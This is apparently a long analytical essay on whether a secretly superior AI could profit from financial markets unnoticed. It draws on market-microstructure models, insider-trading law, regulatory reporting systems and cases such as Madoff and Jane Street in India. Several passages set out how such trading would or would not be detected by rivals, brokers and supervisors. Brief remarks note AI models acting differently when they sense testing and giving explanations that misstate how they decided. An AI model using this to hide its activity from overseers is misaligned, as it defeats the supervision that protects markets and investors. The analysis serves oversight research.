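Kyle's market makers never find out how much the informed trader bought. If they did, they could divide the order by β and calculate v exactly. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) models an insider who must publish each trade before making the next. The insider trades partly at random to make the published trades harder to interpret. Prices still become accurate sooner than without disclosure, and the insider earns less.

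Under the formulas that Vives gives for this model, an insider in the $50 share who must disclose trades earns $100,000 however many rounds there are, if the day's total noise trading stays the same. An insider who trades continuously in secret earns nearly $200,000, so disclosure removes the entire gain from trading gradually.

Rivals can also learn from unpublished past trades. In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) model traders who know nothing about the share's value but get a rough signal of what informed investors have already bought. These back-runners then buy too and take part of the remaining profit. The informed investors respond by trading less predictably, unless the signals are very poor. With ten back-runners, they respond this way even when the error in a signal is about as large as all the noise trading in the market.

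Some evidence suggests that real firms do this. Yang and Zhu cite a study of Swedish shares in which some high-speed traders first sold to large institutions that were buying. If the institutions kept buying for long enough, the traders started buying too. Canadian data show a similar pattern. These traders did not need to know why the institutions were buying, so a rival could share in a superior AI's profits without suspecting that the AI existed.

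Treating private investors as the noise traders, Yang and Zhu also estimated that institutional investors' profits from information in US shares equal 0.7% to 0.8% of the value that private investors trade, or tens of billions of dollars a year. They put back-runners' profits at 0.05% to 0.3% of that value, or billions of dollars a year. These estimates are very rough because they come from a simplified model with only two trading periods. But the figure for institutions covers every informed institution in the market, so a hidden AI that wanted tens of billions a year from US shares would have to take much of that money from firms that already earn it.

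### State secrets in share prices

In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices which material fuelled the American hydrogen bomb. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and colleagues who knew the answer would not tell him. So he listed the materials the bomb might use, looked up the companies that produced them, and compared their share prices. Lithium Corporation of America stood out. He circulated a paper called *The Stock Market Speaks*, and RAND quickly withdrew and destroyed it.

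Joseph Newhard repeated Alchian's analysis in a 2014 article. He looked at the share prices of the same kinds of company around March 1, 1954, when the United States tested a bomb fuelled with a lithium compound at Bikini Atoll. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within three weeks and ended the month 28% higher. They gained 461% over the whole of 1954, while the Dow Jones index of large companies gained 44%.

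The data don't show who was buying. Alchian recalled many years later that the price had risen before the test, which would suggest that the buyers knew about the programme or the company's orders. Newhard's March figures come from after the explosion, when outsiders could also have been guessing. This is also only one case, and people remember it because Alchian was right.

*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), by Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu, is a more systematic study. It uses declassified documents to date US officials' secret approval of attempts to overthrow foreign governments, including those of Iran, Guatemala and Chile. It examines companies whose property those governments had seized, since a successful coup might lead to its return. For each company, it compares the share's return after an approval with the return predicted from the wider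 market's movement.

Shares in a company that had lost all its property gained an extra 9% on average over the four days after an approval, and more than 13% over 16 days. These gains were larger in total than those after the coups themselves. Approvals of the operations against Cuba had no such effect. Those plans were badly executed and widely known, so a secret approval gave investors little good news. This contrast makes coincidence a less likely explanation for the other results.

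So somebody probably traded on news of the approvals, or passed it on to people who did. Prices kept rising for days, as Kyle's model predicts when an informed trader buys gradually, although a slowly spreading rumour would produce the same pattern. In either case, the information reached the price even though the government operation was secret.

But the three economists knew where to look, because they were working decades after the events and had the dates, the companies and the outcome. Someone who saw United Fruit's shares rise 9% in a week in the early 1950s could have thought of many reasons other than a planned coup in Guatemala. Alchian had no documents, but he had a precise question and a short list of possible answers.

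An AI that made thousands of small, unrelated bets would leave an observer no single price to interpret. If its owner instead bet on the AI's own progress by buying shares in chip makers and electricity companies, the trades would fall on stocks that people already watch for signs of AI progress. An observer who suspected a secret breakthrough would have a short list of stocks to check, much like Alchian's.

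### That someone is informed, what they know, and who they are

Observers might learn that somebody in the market is informed without learning anything else. Market makers can see that they keep selling just before prices rise, and researchers can estimate the amount of informed trading from public totals. *Cross-sectional Identification of Informed Trading* uses the fact that investors who buy one share on private information often sell others to pay for it. Its method compares total orders and price impacts across many securities to estimate how much of the trading in each comes from people with private information, but it does not identify those people. A single purchase reveals much less, because orders move prices by about the same amount whoever sends them, as *The "double" square-root law* found.

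Working out what the informed trader knows is harder. The price gives an estimate of v, which is enough for someone who just wants to trade, but not the reason for it. A share could rise from $50 to $52 because of a coming takeover, a new drug or an error in the company's accounts.

Brunnermeier expects AI to make this harder still. To infer the information behind a price, people need to know how other traders turn information into orders, and they may be unable to understand how an AI does so. He cites the 2016 Go match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, in which professional commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's best moves for a mistake. Rivals might similarly dismiss an AI's purchases as mistakes. They would have less reason to after prices had repeatedly moved in the AI's favor, though they might still not know why it had bought.

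Neither the price nor the total order identifies the trader, but a broker knows who its clients are, and brokers don't always keep client information confidential. Yang and Zhu cite evidence that some have told their best clients about informed orders, and that those clients then made money by trading in the same direction. Even the trader's name may not reveal the AI, because it may belong to an ordinary-looking fund.

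### Whether traders would notice first

Mollick's suggestion that traders would be the first to know about a superhuman AI is plausible if it means knowing that somebody has become much better informed. In Kyle's model, market makers know from the start how well informed the insider is. If they are instead wrong about this, the model can give a rough idea of how soon they would notice.

The market makers in the $50 share expect an informed trader who can foresee differences from the current price with a standard deviation of $2. A new trader replaces the old one and can foresee differences with a standard deviation of $4. Until the market makers change λ, the new trader makes an average of $400,000 a round. The noise traders still lose $100,000, and the market makers, who expected to break even, lose the other $300,000. The market makers' results have a standard deviation of about $583,000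 a round, so their average loss reaches twice its standard error after only about 15 rounds.

A smaller advantage takes much longer to detect. If the new trader can foresee differences of $2.20, the market makers lose an average of $21,000 a round and need about 450 rounds to reach the same confidence. That is nearly two years at one round a day in one share. But a firm that makes markets in 450 unrelated shares could collect as much evidence in a day if the AI traded in all of them.

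Once the market makers in the $4 case know how well informed the trader is, they double λ, and the trader makes $200,000 a round instead of $400,000, which is still twice what the old trader made. An AI's owner would therefore lose much less if others discovered that some unknown trader was well informed than if they discovered the AI's method, which rivals could copy.

The calculation also makes detection look too easy, because it assumes that market makers know exactly what they ought to earn. Real firms don't know this, because their profits change with volatility, competition and the mix of customers. A strategy can also fail for ordinary reasons. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published methods of predicting share returns. The methods earned 26% less in the years just after the original data ended,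 and 58% less after publication. Some had probably worked only by chance, and investors who read the research may have used up the profits from others. A trader whose strategy lost half its return would therefore have a good explanation that didn't involve a secret AI.

In August 2007, Medallion and many other computer-driven funds suffered sudden, unexplained losses while the market as a whole looked fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by simulating a simple strategy of buying shares that had just fallen and selling those that had just risen. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days and gained nearly 6% on the fourth. They concluded that one or more large funds had probably had to sell in a hurry, which pushed prices against everyone with similar holdings. Traders noticed the losses at once, and researchers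 had a good explanation within weeks, but the researchers could only infer that such a fund existed, not identify it.

Losses to a superior AI would have a different pattern. Prices distorted by a forced sale tend to recover, as they did on the fourth day in 2007. A better forecaster pushes prices towards their proper level, so there is no reason to expect them to reverse, and the losses would continue. If the AI traded widely, the losses would appear in strategies that had little in common. A single firm might blame its own models for a while, but investors with money in dozens of funds, and the banks that lend to those funds, could see much sooner that many good traders were doing worse at the same time.

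They would then have to decide whether the cause was one extraordinary system or many ordinary ones. Trading firms already use AI and expect their rivals' systems to keep improving, so they would predict falling profits across the industry even if nobody had a secret breakthrough. Traders might well suspect AI within months, but they could not conclude from their losses alone that a single lab was far ahead.

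## What the law allows and what must be reported

Rival traders may suspect that somebody is forecasting prices unusually well, but brokers, regulators and tax authorities can identify who made the trades. Often they would find nothing illegal. American and European law generally let people profit from analysing public information better than everyone else, and neither limits how sophisticated the analysis may be.

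### Public information and inside information

In the United States, insider trading is a kind of fraud. Trading on secret information is fraudulent if it deceives someone to whom the trader owes a duty of trust. A director owes such a duty to the company's shareholders, so she cannot buy their shares while keeping good news from them. The Supreme Court ruled in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that knowing more than the seller does not by itself create a duty, and it overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), it ruled that people commit fraud if they secretly trade on information that an employer or client entrusted to them.

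The EU's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on who owes a duty to whom. It defines inside information as precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to a company or its securities and would probably have a significant effect on their price. People who have such information may not trade on it if they know or should know that it is inside information.

Under the regulation's preamble, research based on public data does not normally count as inside information. The exceptions are research that the market expects and uses to set prices, and research from a recognised commentator. A lab famous for its published forecasts could therefore be liable for trading just before it published one.

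Traders also must not manipulate prices. Buying a share because it looks cheap is legal, even if the purchase pushes the price up. Spoofing, in which a trader places orders that they plan to cancel, to give a false impression of demand, is illegal. American authorities generally have to prove intent, while the EU rule can also cover trading that is likely to mislead others. This difference matters for an AI that learns by trial and error, because it might discover that misleading orders are profitable without anyone having told it to mislead. Even leading firms get into disputes about manipulation, as Jane Street did with India's regulator in 2025.

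### A lab's forecasts, its secrets and its employees

A lab that trades on its model's forecasts takes the least legal risk if the model uses only public data, such as company accounts, court rulings and weather reports. Legally, this is the same as a hedge fund trading on its analysts' research.

It is hard to know what information went into a forecast. Brunnermeier cites Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, on the point that AI firms receive their customers' private knowledge through the questions customers ask. If a trading model had learned from a law firm's draft merger agreement, its forecast for the shares of a company in the merger might rest on inside information, and the forecast alone would not show this.

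Trading on the lab's own unannounced progress is harder to judge. Suppose a lab knows that its next model will do most of what an accounting program does, and sells short the shares of the company that makes the program. This probably doesn't count as deception under American law, because the secret is the lab's own. A company may likewise buy some shares in another company before announcing a bid for it. But the lab could break the law if it traded its own shares, or if the secret belonged partly to someone else, such as a chip maker that had shared its delivery schedule in confidence.

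In the EU the same short sale would be riskier, because the lab's knowledge might count as precise and as relating indirectly to the software company. A launch date and test results are more likely to count as precise than a general belief that AI will advance quickly. The regulation lets traders act on knowledge of their own decision to trade, but a plan to launch a product is not a decision to trade.

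An employee who made that trade without permission would have the weakest defence, because the secret belongs to the lab and the employee has usually promised to protect it. An engineer could therefore commit fraud by making the same short sale that an American lab could make lawfully.

### The Panuwat case

American courts are still deciding how far an employee's duty extends to shares in other companies. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation. In 2016 he learned that Medivation was about to be sold, and he quickly bought options on shares in Incyte, a drug company with no part in the deal. Incyte's shares rose when the sale became public. Lawyers call this shadow trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Panuwat, and Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind.

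A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* (Baker and Erroll, 2024) reports that the judge fined him about $321,000, three times his profit, and permanently barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. According to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*, the court reasoned that the two companies belonged to the same small part of the drug industry, so news about one was important for the other. Panuwat had broken his duty to Medivation by trading on that news.

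Panuwat appealed, and three judges heard the case on June 11, 2026. Much of the argument was about Medivation's trading policy, which prohibited employees from using the company's secrets to trade in other public companies, "including" its significant partners, customers, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that this list is complete and that it doesn't cover Incyte, because Incyte and Medivation made different drugs for different cancers. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's broader reading a "stretch", while another thought the policy's wording was deliberate. Akin Gump expected Panuwat to win a new trial at most. Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, a running list of news about the case, showed no decision by the end of July.

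A victory for Panuwat might do little to protect an AI lab's employees. The companies most affected by a lab's progress include its chip suppliers, cloud providers and competitors, and a policy like Medivation's would cover them even on his narrow reading. The SEC's broader reading would matter more for trades in companies with no such link, such as a power company that doesn't sell to the lab.

Illegal profits would also be an unreliable way to pay for AI. The Deep Dive (2026) reports a Supreme Court decision that lets the SEC recover such profits without proving that any investor lost money. The SEC collected roughly $1.4 billion this way in fiscal 2025, excluding some large recoveries.

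### Who sees the trading

Many organisations keep records that would show part of what a hidden AI was doing. Most of these records exist to catch fraud, unpaid tax or dangerous borrowing.

| Record | What it shows | Who sees it | How soon | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker and clearing-house records | Trades, positions and loans | The broker and clearing house; regulators in part daily, otherwise on request | The same day | Preventing unpaid trades and excessive risk |
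| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Every order for shares and listed options, with a coded customer number | The SEC, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA | From the next trading day | Catching manipulation and explaining crashes |
| Electronic blue sheets (US) | Completed trades, with the customer's name and tax number | The SEC, exchanges and FINRA | After a request | Investigating insider trading and manipulation |
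| Large-trader registration (US) | Who controls very active accounts | The SEC | Soon after the trader reaches the threshold | Explaining sudden market movements |
| Options and futures position reports (US) | Large positions, by customer or account | Exchanges and federal regulators | Daily | Catching manipulation and oversized positions |
| Form 13F (US) | A large manager's US-listed shares and some options | Everyone | Up to 45 days after each quarter | Showing how institutions invest |
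| Form PF (US) | A private fund's size, borrowing and returns | Federal regulators, in confidence | Usually 60 days after the quarter for large hedge fund managers | Spotting risks to the financial system |
| EU transaction reports | Completed trades, with the buyer and seller | National regulators | By the end of the next working day | Catching insider dealing and manipulation |
| Identity checks | The people behind an account | The bank or broker; authorities on request | When the account opens | Catching money laundering |
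| Ownership registers | The people behind a company | Authorities, and sometimes the public | After the company registers or changes hands | Catching money laundering |
| Audited accounts | Yearly assets, debts and profits | Owners, lenders and some regulators | Months after the year ends | Catching false accounts |
| Tax returns | Yearly profits and who received them | The tax authority | Months after the year ends | Collecting tax |

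The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is the most detailed of these. The SEC proposed it in May 2010, weeks after a "flash crash" in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators previously had to piece together an order's history from several systems, which the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes as slow and prone to error. The CAT follows each order from the moment a broker receives it until the customer gets the shares or cancels. It collected 154 trillion events in 2024.

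The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) no longer contains customers' names. The SEC stopped requiring Americans' names in February 2025. In January 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) extended this change to foreigners and companies and allowed the exchanges to delete the names they already had. Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers using the coded number, but to identify the customer they have to ask a broker, usually through the electronic blue sheets system.

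The SEC would in any case have a name on file for a trader on the scale that matters here. Anyone who trades $20 million of US-listed shares and options in a day, or $200 million in a month, has to register as a large trader. The trader in the earlier example, who buys $10 million of each of 1,000 shares, would trade 500 times the daily threshold. The SEC gives each large trader a number, which the trader must pass on to its brokers, and can then ask the brokers for records of all trades under that number.

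The public sees far less. Form 13F, a quarterly list of holdings, shows very little of Medallion's trading but much more of what a fund does if it makes a few large bets and keeps them. If a lab bought shares in chip makers and held them for a year, the form would show much of its strategy, as it did for Aschenbrenner's fund.

Form PF gives regulators a fund's returns, and large hedge fund managers must also use it to report certain severe losses and demands for collateral within 72 hours. An equally extreme gain triggers no such report, because it does not threaten the fund's lenders.

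### Rules that regulators have cut back or delayed

US regulators have been reducing several of these requirements. The SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) postponed a new version of the form from October 2026 to July 2027. The new version would require large hedge fund managers to report more about their investments, borrowing and performance, according to Finance Magnates' *SEC, CFTC Delay Private Fund Reporting as Filing Pool May Shrink 43%*.

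Regulators may also require fewer managers to file. In April 2026 they proposed raising the general filing threshold from $150 million of private-fund assets to $1 billion, and the threshold for large hedge fund managers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion (Mayer Brown, 2026). The SEC expects the first change to exempt about half of the filers but still cover more than 90% of the assets, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026). A fund the size of Medallion would still have to report, but a new fund might make spectacular returns for a year or two before it was large enough to have to file.

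The CAT has shrunk mainly because of cost and privacy. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year to run, but the 2025 budget was originally $248 million. Savings have reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC OKs Cheaper Overhaul for Stock Trade Tracking System* (2026), one saving came from ending the daily delivery of provisional links between related orders, which regulators can now request instead. Members of Congress have objected to the collection of personal data and the risk of hacking, including in a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026). These concerns are serious because a thief who copied the CAT with names attached would know how millions of people invest.

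The SEC now plans to run the system itself. Its chairman told the exchanges in August that his staff would draft a rule to replace the one that created the CAT (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Brokers and exchanges would report to the SEC or an organisation it chose, using the existing technology. He does not expect the change to be complete before late 2027.

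In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new federal ownership register. It also delayed from 2026 to 2028 a rule requiring many investment advisers to run anti-money-laundering programmes. The EU's highest court ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022, but authorities can still use them, and newer rules give access to journalists and others with a legitimate interest.

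Most of these changes make it slower to connect a trade with a person, but the trade itself stays on record. The changes are a small problem for an investigator who already suspects a particular firm, but a bigger one for someone searching all the data for unusually successful traders.

### What Jane Street paid for privacy

Closely held trading firms do not have to publish their results, as The Business Times' *Jane Street repaying US$5.5 billion loan in overhaul of debt load* (2026) points out. But a firm that borrows money usually has to show its results to lenders. Jane Street had borrowed from a wide range of investors, who received regular figures that often reached the press.

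In August 2026 Jane Street raised $14.6 billion in private debt from a smaller group of investors, including Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity, as Doherty and colleagues reported. Most of the money replaced about $11 billion of older debt. debtserious, in *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, summarises a Bloomberg report that the private debt would spare the firm the quarterly disclosures its public bonds required. 华尔街见闻 cites a Financial Times report that the firm was willing to pay more to disclose less, and that the change would also bring one-off costs of several hundred million dollars.

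The interest rates give a rough idea of the yearly price. The new notes maturing in 2033 pay 7.686%, according to The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* (2026). An earlier issue maturing in the same year, described in The DESK's *Jane Street issues US$1.35 billion bond*, pays 6.75%. On $11.1 billion of debt, the difference of 0.936 percentage points comes to about $104 million a year, or 0.3% of Jane Street's 2025 trading revenue.

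Privacy probably accounts for only part of that sum. Market interest rates may have risen between the two issues, and Jane Street had just lost about $15 billion in a month. Private deals are also quicker to arrange, according to Clifford Chance's *Navigating privately placed high-yield bonds* (2026). However, the interest rate does not reflect the disadvantage of depending on fewer lenders, which the rating agency Fitch warned could make the firm less flexible in raising money, according to Outlook Business' *Jane Street plans to repay its $5.5 billion floating-rate loan early*.

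Still, even if the whole $104 million was for privacy, that was a small expense for a firm of this size. The secrecy was also incomplete. Jane Street had to tell potential lenders about its July loss to sell the notes, and the Financial Times reported the loss within days. A lab that financed its trading with its own money would not have to persuade lenders, but few labs have billions of dollars to spare.

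### Whether anyone has to report the AI

Supervisors can often use these records to reconstruct who traded, when and through which broker. But no general rule in the United States or the EU requires a firm to report that a lawful profit came from an unusually capable AI.

EU rules come closest to requiring firms to disclose a superior AI. When a computer program makes an investment decision, the firm's transaction report must include a code for that program. Investment firms that use trading algorithms must also notify their regulator, which can demand a description of their strategies. But the code doesn't show whether the program is ten lines long or a superhuman model, and almost every large trading firm uses algorithms, so the notification doesn't single out a firm with a superior AI. A regulator could learn about the AI by demanding a description of the firm's strategies, if it had a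 reason to ask that firm.

An insider-trading investigation could give a firm a reason to disclose its AI. Investigators look for people who buy shortly before good news, and a very good forecaster would do that repeatedly. The firm would want to prove that it had used only public data, and the obvious way is to show how its model reached the forecast. The more accurate the AI, the more often its owner might have to do this. SEC investigations are normally confidential, however, so officials could learn about the AI long before the public did.

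A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires large AI developers to tell a state office about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Such a report could reveal that a powerful model exists, even if it didn't mention trading.

### Brunnermeier's warning

Even a supervisor who knew about the AI might not be able to tell what it was doing. This is an example of what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding. Engineers can record all of a neural network's inputs and outputs, but they often cannot use that record to reliably explain a decision. The AI's own explanation may not describe how it really decided.

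Ordinary supervision relies on inspectors being able to understand the evidence once they have enough of it. A bank examiner who finds hidden losses in a human trader's account can work out what the trader did and why. Brunnermeier thinks unauthorised trading by an AI would be harder to detect, because its strategy may make no sense to the examiner and its goals may never have been fully specified. Testing the system before a firm uses it is of limited help, because some models have behaved differently in experiments when they found signs of being tested.

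Supervisors are easier for the AI to predict, because their speeches, rules and past decisions are in its training data.

He proposes sending slow, simple orders to one trading venue and fast orders dominated by AI to another. If the AI venue malfunctioned, people could keep trading on the other, and a regulator could shut down AI trading without stopping the whole market. He also wants supervisors to have better AI than the firms they supervise, so no company could release a model to the public until the supervisor had a more capable one.

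He also proposes requiring human approval for large decisions. He acknowledges that people who have to approve too many decisions stop checking them, and that someone who cannot understand a trade approves it blindly. Approval would then give the firm a person to blame without giving it more control.

### Objections to his proposals

Separate venues would make trading more expensive, because splitting a market leaves fewer buyers and sellers in each part. Brunnermeier acknowledges this but thinks the added safety in a crisis justifies it. Whether it does depends on how likely the crisis is, and he says that he is studying an extreme case and that AI's benefits for finance probably outweigh the risks.

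It would also be hard to decide which orders belong on which venue. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be "AI-centaurs", people who work with an AI, and a person who types in an order that an AI recommended looks like any other customer. If the same share had noticeably different prices on the two venues, traders would buy it on one and sell it on the other, which would carry the AI's influence into the human market. But the proposal would have an advantage that Brunnermeier does not discuss, because firms would have to declare which orders came from an AI, and no US rule now requires them to do that.

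Giving supervisors the best AI would be expensive, and they would probably have to get it from the companies they supervise. The CAT's budget for 2026 is about equal to Jane Street's trading revenue on an average trading day in 2025. A more capable model might also be just as hard to understand, so officials would be trusting one opaque system to explain another. And a government agency with the most powerful AI in the country would worry many of the people who fear a secret lead in AI.

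Supervisors may also need to understand less about how a firm chooses its trades than Brunnermeier suggests. The US tax authority recovered billions of dollars from Medallion's owners without learning how the fund chose its trades. Regulators can limit borrowing, punish spoofing and take back illegal profits by looking at what a firm did. Understanding how it chose its trades matters more when the law depends on why someone traded, as it does with inside information. For collusion between AI systems, Brunnermeier suggests judging firms by the results and making them prove their innocence. This could punish firms whose programs had only reacted to the same news.

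His rule about more capable supervisors also wouldn't cover a lab that kept its best model hidden for its own trading, because the rule applies only when a company wants to release a model or an AI-based financial product to the public.

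## How unusual trading profits have been noticed

A supervisor can see how much money an AI's trades make even without being able to tell how the AI chooses them. A trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 typically needs four years for their average excess return to be two standard errors above zero, while a trader with a ratio of 7 needs about a month.

Two standard errors is a weak test when applied to many traders, because about 2.3% of traders with no skill would pass it by luck, or about 230 out of 10,000. A supervisor searching 10,000 accounts for real skill would need a threshold of about 4.4 standard errors to keep the chance of even one lucky pass to 5%. A trader with a ratio of 1 needs almost 20 years to reach that threshold, one with a ratio of 2 needs about five years, and one with a ratio of 7 needs less than five months.

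Those figures are for someone who sees the whole account, such as the owner, an accountant or the main lender. A broker who sees only a twentieth of the trader's independent bets needs 20 times as many months of results. For a ratio of 7, that means about 20 months to reach two standard errors and eight years to reach 4.4. A partial record can also be misleading. If a trader buys one bank's shares and shorts another's, someone who sees only the purchases mostly sees the general movement of bank shares, which the short position cancels out.

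Even a complete record can look skilful for other reasons. A fund that insures other investors against a crash earns a steady income until there is a crash. A fund whose assets rarely change hands has to estimate their value, and its estimates may fluctuate less than market prices would. A manager can also invent the results. Regulators have seen all of these, and when they have searched for unusually good returns, they have mostly been looking for fraud.

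### The search for returns that looked too good

The SEC's Aberrational Performance Inquiry used software to look for unusual hedge fund returns by comparing them with the funds' stated strategies and other benchmarks. The SEC (2011) described this method when it announced four of the resulting cases. Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* reports that the head of enforcement told Congress in March 2011 that his staff were looking for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. The SEC later said that it had no fixed threshold. It looked for very high returns and for returns that stayed steady in volatile markets.

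The largest of the four cases concerned the Millennium Global Emerging Credit Fund, which reported assets of $844 million at its peak in 2008. (It was unrelated to the Millennium that Renaissance sued.) The SEC alleged that the fund's manager invented prices for two rarely traded assets and had friendly brokers pass those prices to the people who valued the fund. This overstated the value of the two assets by up to $163 million and helped attract at least $410 million from new investors.

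In the second case, the SEC alleged that ThinkStrategy, a New York firm with about $520 million, had exaggerated its results and made them look steadier than they were. The other two funds were much smaller, and the alleged offences had little to do with forecasting. One manager was accused of secretly putting his clients' money into a struggling company he chaired, and the other firm was accused of lying to investors about its conflicts of interest. SEC officials said that odd returns in cases like these were a sign that "something else was amiss".

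The SEC's Aberrational Performance Inquiry had led to six enforcement actions by June 2012, according to the agency's chair (Hamilton, 2012, *Chairman Schapiro Lauds SEC's Use of Aberrational Performance Inquiry*). A seventh followed in October, against a firm that had once managed $1 billion and had allegedly inflated its returns to hide losses (Ogg, 2012, *SEC Charges Former $1 Billion Hedge Fund Advisory Firm*). Seven cases are few for a search of thousands of funds, but the method does seem to pick out funds that are more likely to have done something wrong. Funds that later faced charges or lawsuits had been more likely to show statistical warning signs, such as suspiciously few losing months, according to research summarised by the CFA Institute (2013).

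None of the four cases announced in 2011 involved a manager who was secretly better at forecasting than he admitted. The software would presumably flag such a manager too, but officials would find real trades and real profits. An SEC official said that some of the funds on the list were "just very good" performers, according to an article reposted by BATR Daily Business Report (2011). He would not say how many of the flagged funds the SEC investigated. A fund that earned its money with a superior AI might therefore spend years on a government list of suspicious funds without anyone learning about the AI. The search could cover only firms that reported their returns.

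### Madoff's steady returns

Bernard Madoff's fraud is the best-known case in which people noticed impossible returns and the authorities still failed to act. Madoff claimed to make steady profits for his clients by trading shares and options, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, investigated the agency's failure and found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) also lists two articles from 2001 that questioned how Madoff's returns could be so consistent.

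One complainant sent the SEC several versions of his analysis between 2000 and 2005. The last, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs.

Some of the best reasoning came from Renaissance, which had invested with Madoff through another hedge fund. Nat Simons, the founder's son, managed the investment and couldn't work out Madoff's strategy. Newsday's *East Setauket firm triggered Madoff probe in 2004* reports that he wrote to colleagues, "Madoff's head would look pretty good above Eliot Spitzer's mantle," referring to New York's attorney general. The emails dated from November and December 2003, according to Hedgeweek, and an SEC examiner found them by chance during a routine inspection in April 2004. One of them explained that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading, because the exchanges did not have enough volume for the trades he claimed and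 it was inconceivable that he had found anyone to take the other side privately. Renaissance halved its investment and later withdrew the rest.

This argument relies on market capacity. Real trades on that scale would have moved prices and needed counterparties, and one of the 2001 articles had already remarked that Madoff could buy and sell without noticeably affecting the market. A hidden AI would not arouse this particular suspicion, because its trades would be real and would leave as large a trace in the market as its profits implied.

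The SEC could have exposed Madoff by checking with a third party whether he had traded. In 1992 its staff looked at records from the central securities depository, but they got them from Madoff himself. In one of two later examinations, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator for independent trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. In the other, an institution Madoff claimed to use for his trades reported no activity in his account during the period in question, and the official who received the reply did not follow up. The two teams did not know about each other until Madoff told one of them about the other.

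Both teams also discovered that Madoff's little-known investment business made far more money than the market-making firm he was famous for, but none of the examiners treated this as a concern. This finding is the most relevant to a hidden AI, because a lab with an obscure and extremely profitable trading arm would look much the same to an examiner. However, it is only one agency's failure, and Kotz blamed much of it on inexperienced staff who were looking for a different offence. Nobody caught Madoff before he confessed during the 2008 financial crisis, after his clients asked for billions of dollars that he did not have.

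### Jane Street in India

Jane Street attracted a regulator's attention through a lawsuit meant to protect a secret trading strategy. In April 2024 it sued Millennium and two traders who had left to work there, alleging that they had taken the valuable strategy with them. Jane Street tried to keep the details private, but a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India, and the press reported it.

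India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), read the reports and began examining the firm's trades. Its findings are in an interim order of July 3, 2025, which the National Stock Exchange of India circulated as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

The exchange already had a record of every trade, but SEBI still took 15 months to reach a conclusion. It asked the exchange for a report in July 2024 and met Jane Street in August. In December it set up a special team, after noticing strange price swings on days when options expired and a few traders taking by far the largest risks. In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street to stop certain kinds of trading. SEBI concluded that in May the firm was still trading in those ways.

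Four Jane Street companies made a combined ₹36,502 crore in India between January 2023 and March 2025. A crore is 10 million, so this was about $4.3 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate. They made ₹43,289 crore on index options, which was partly offset by losses elsewhere, mostly on futures. They lost ₹288 crore in ordinary share trading, so anyone who saw only those trades would have thought Jane Street was an unsuccessful trader.

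### What SEBI alleged

The options at issue pay out according to an index's level at the close of trading on the day they expire. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains value when it falls. Trading in options on the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian banks' shares, was far larger than trading in the shares themselves. On January 17, 2024, it was 353 times as large, measured by how much of the index the options represented. SEBI argued that a firm could therefore move the index with fairly modest share trading and profit on a much larger options position.

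Jane Street made more from Bank Nifty options on that day than on any other in the period, and the order describes it almost minute by minute. The index had opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., Jane Street bought ₹4,370 crore of the banks' shares and of futures on them. It accounted for 15% to 25% of the trading in nearly all of these shares. Over the same hours it bought puts and sold calls, a bet against the index worth ₹32,115 crore, more than seven times the value of the shares and futures it bought. From 11:49 it sold practically all of those shares and futures. The index closed near its lowest level of the day, and Jane Street made ₹735 crore on the options.

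SEBI found the same pattern on 15 days. It alleged that on six others Jane Street traded heavily towards the end of the day to move the index's closing level in its favour. The firm lost about ₹200 crore on its share and futures trading during the 15 days, and SEBI saw no sensible reason for accepting those losses except to influence the index. SEBI impounded ₹4,843 crore, the firm's whole profit from index options on the 21 days, without deducting the losses. It also barred the firm from trading until the money was deposited.

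### The profit and the alleged offence

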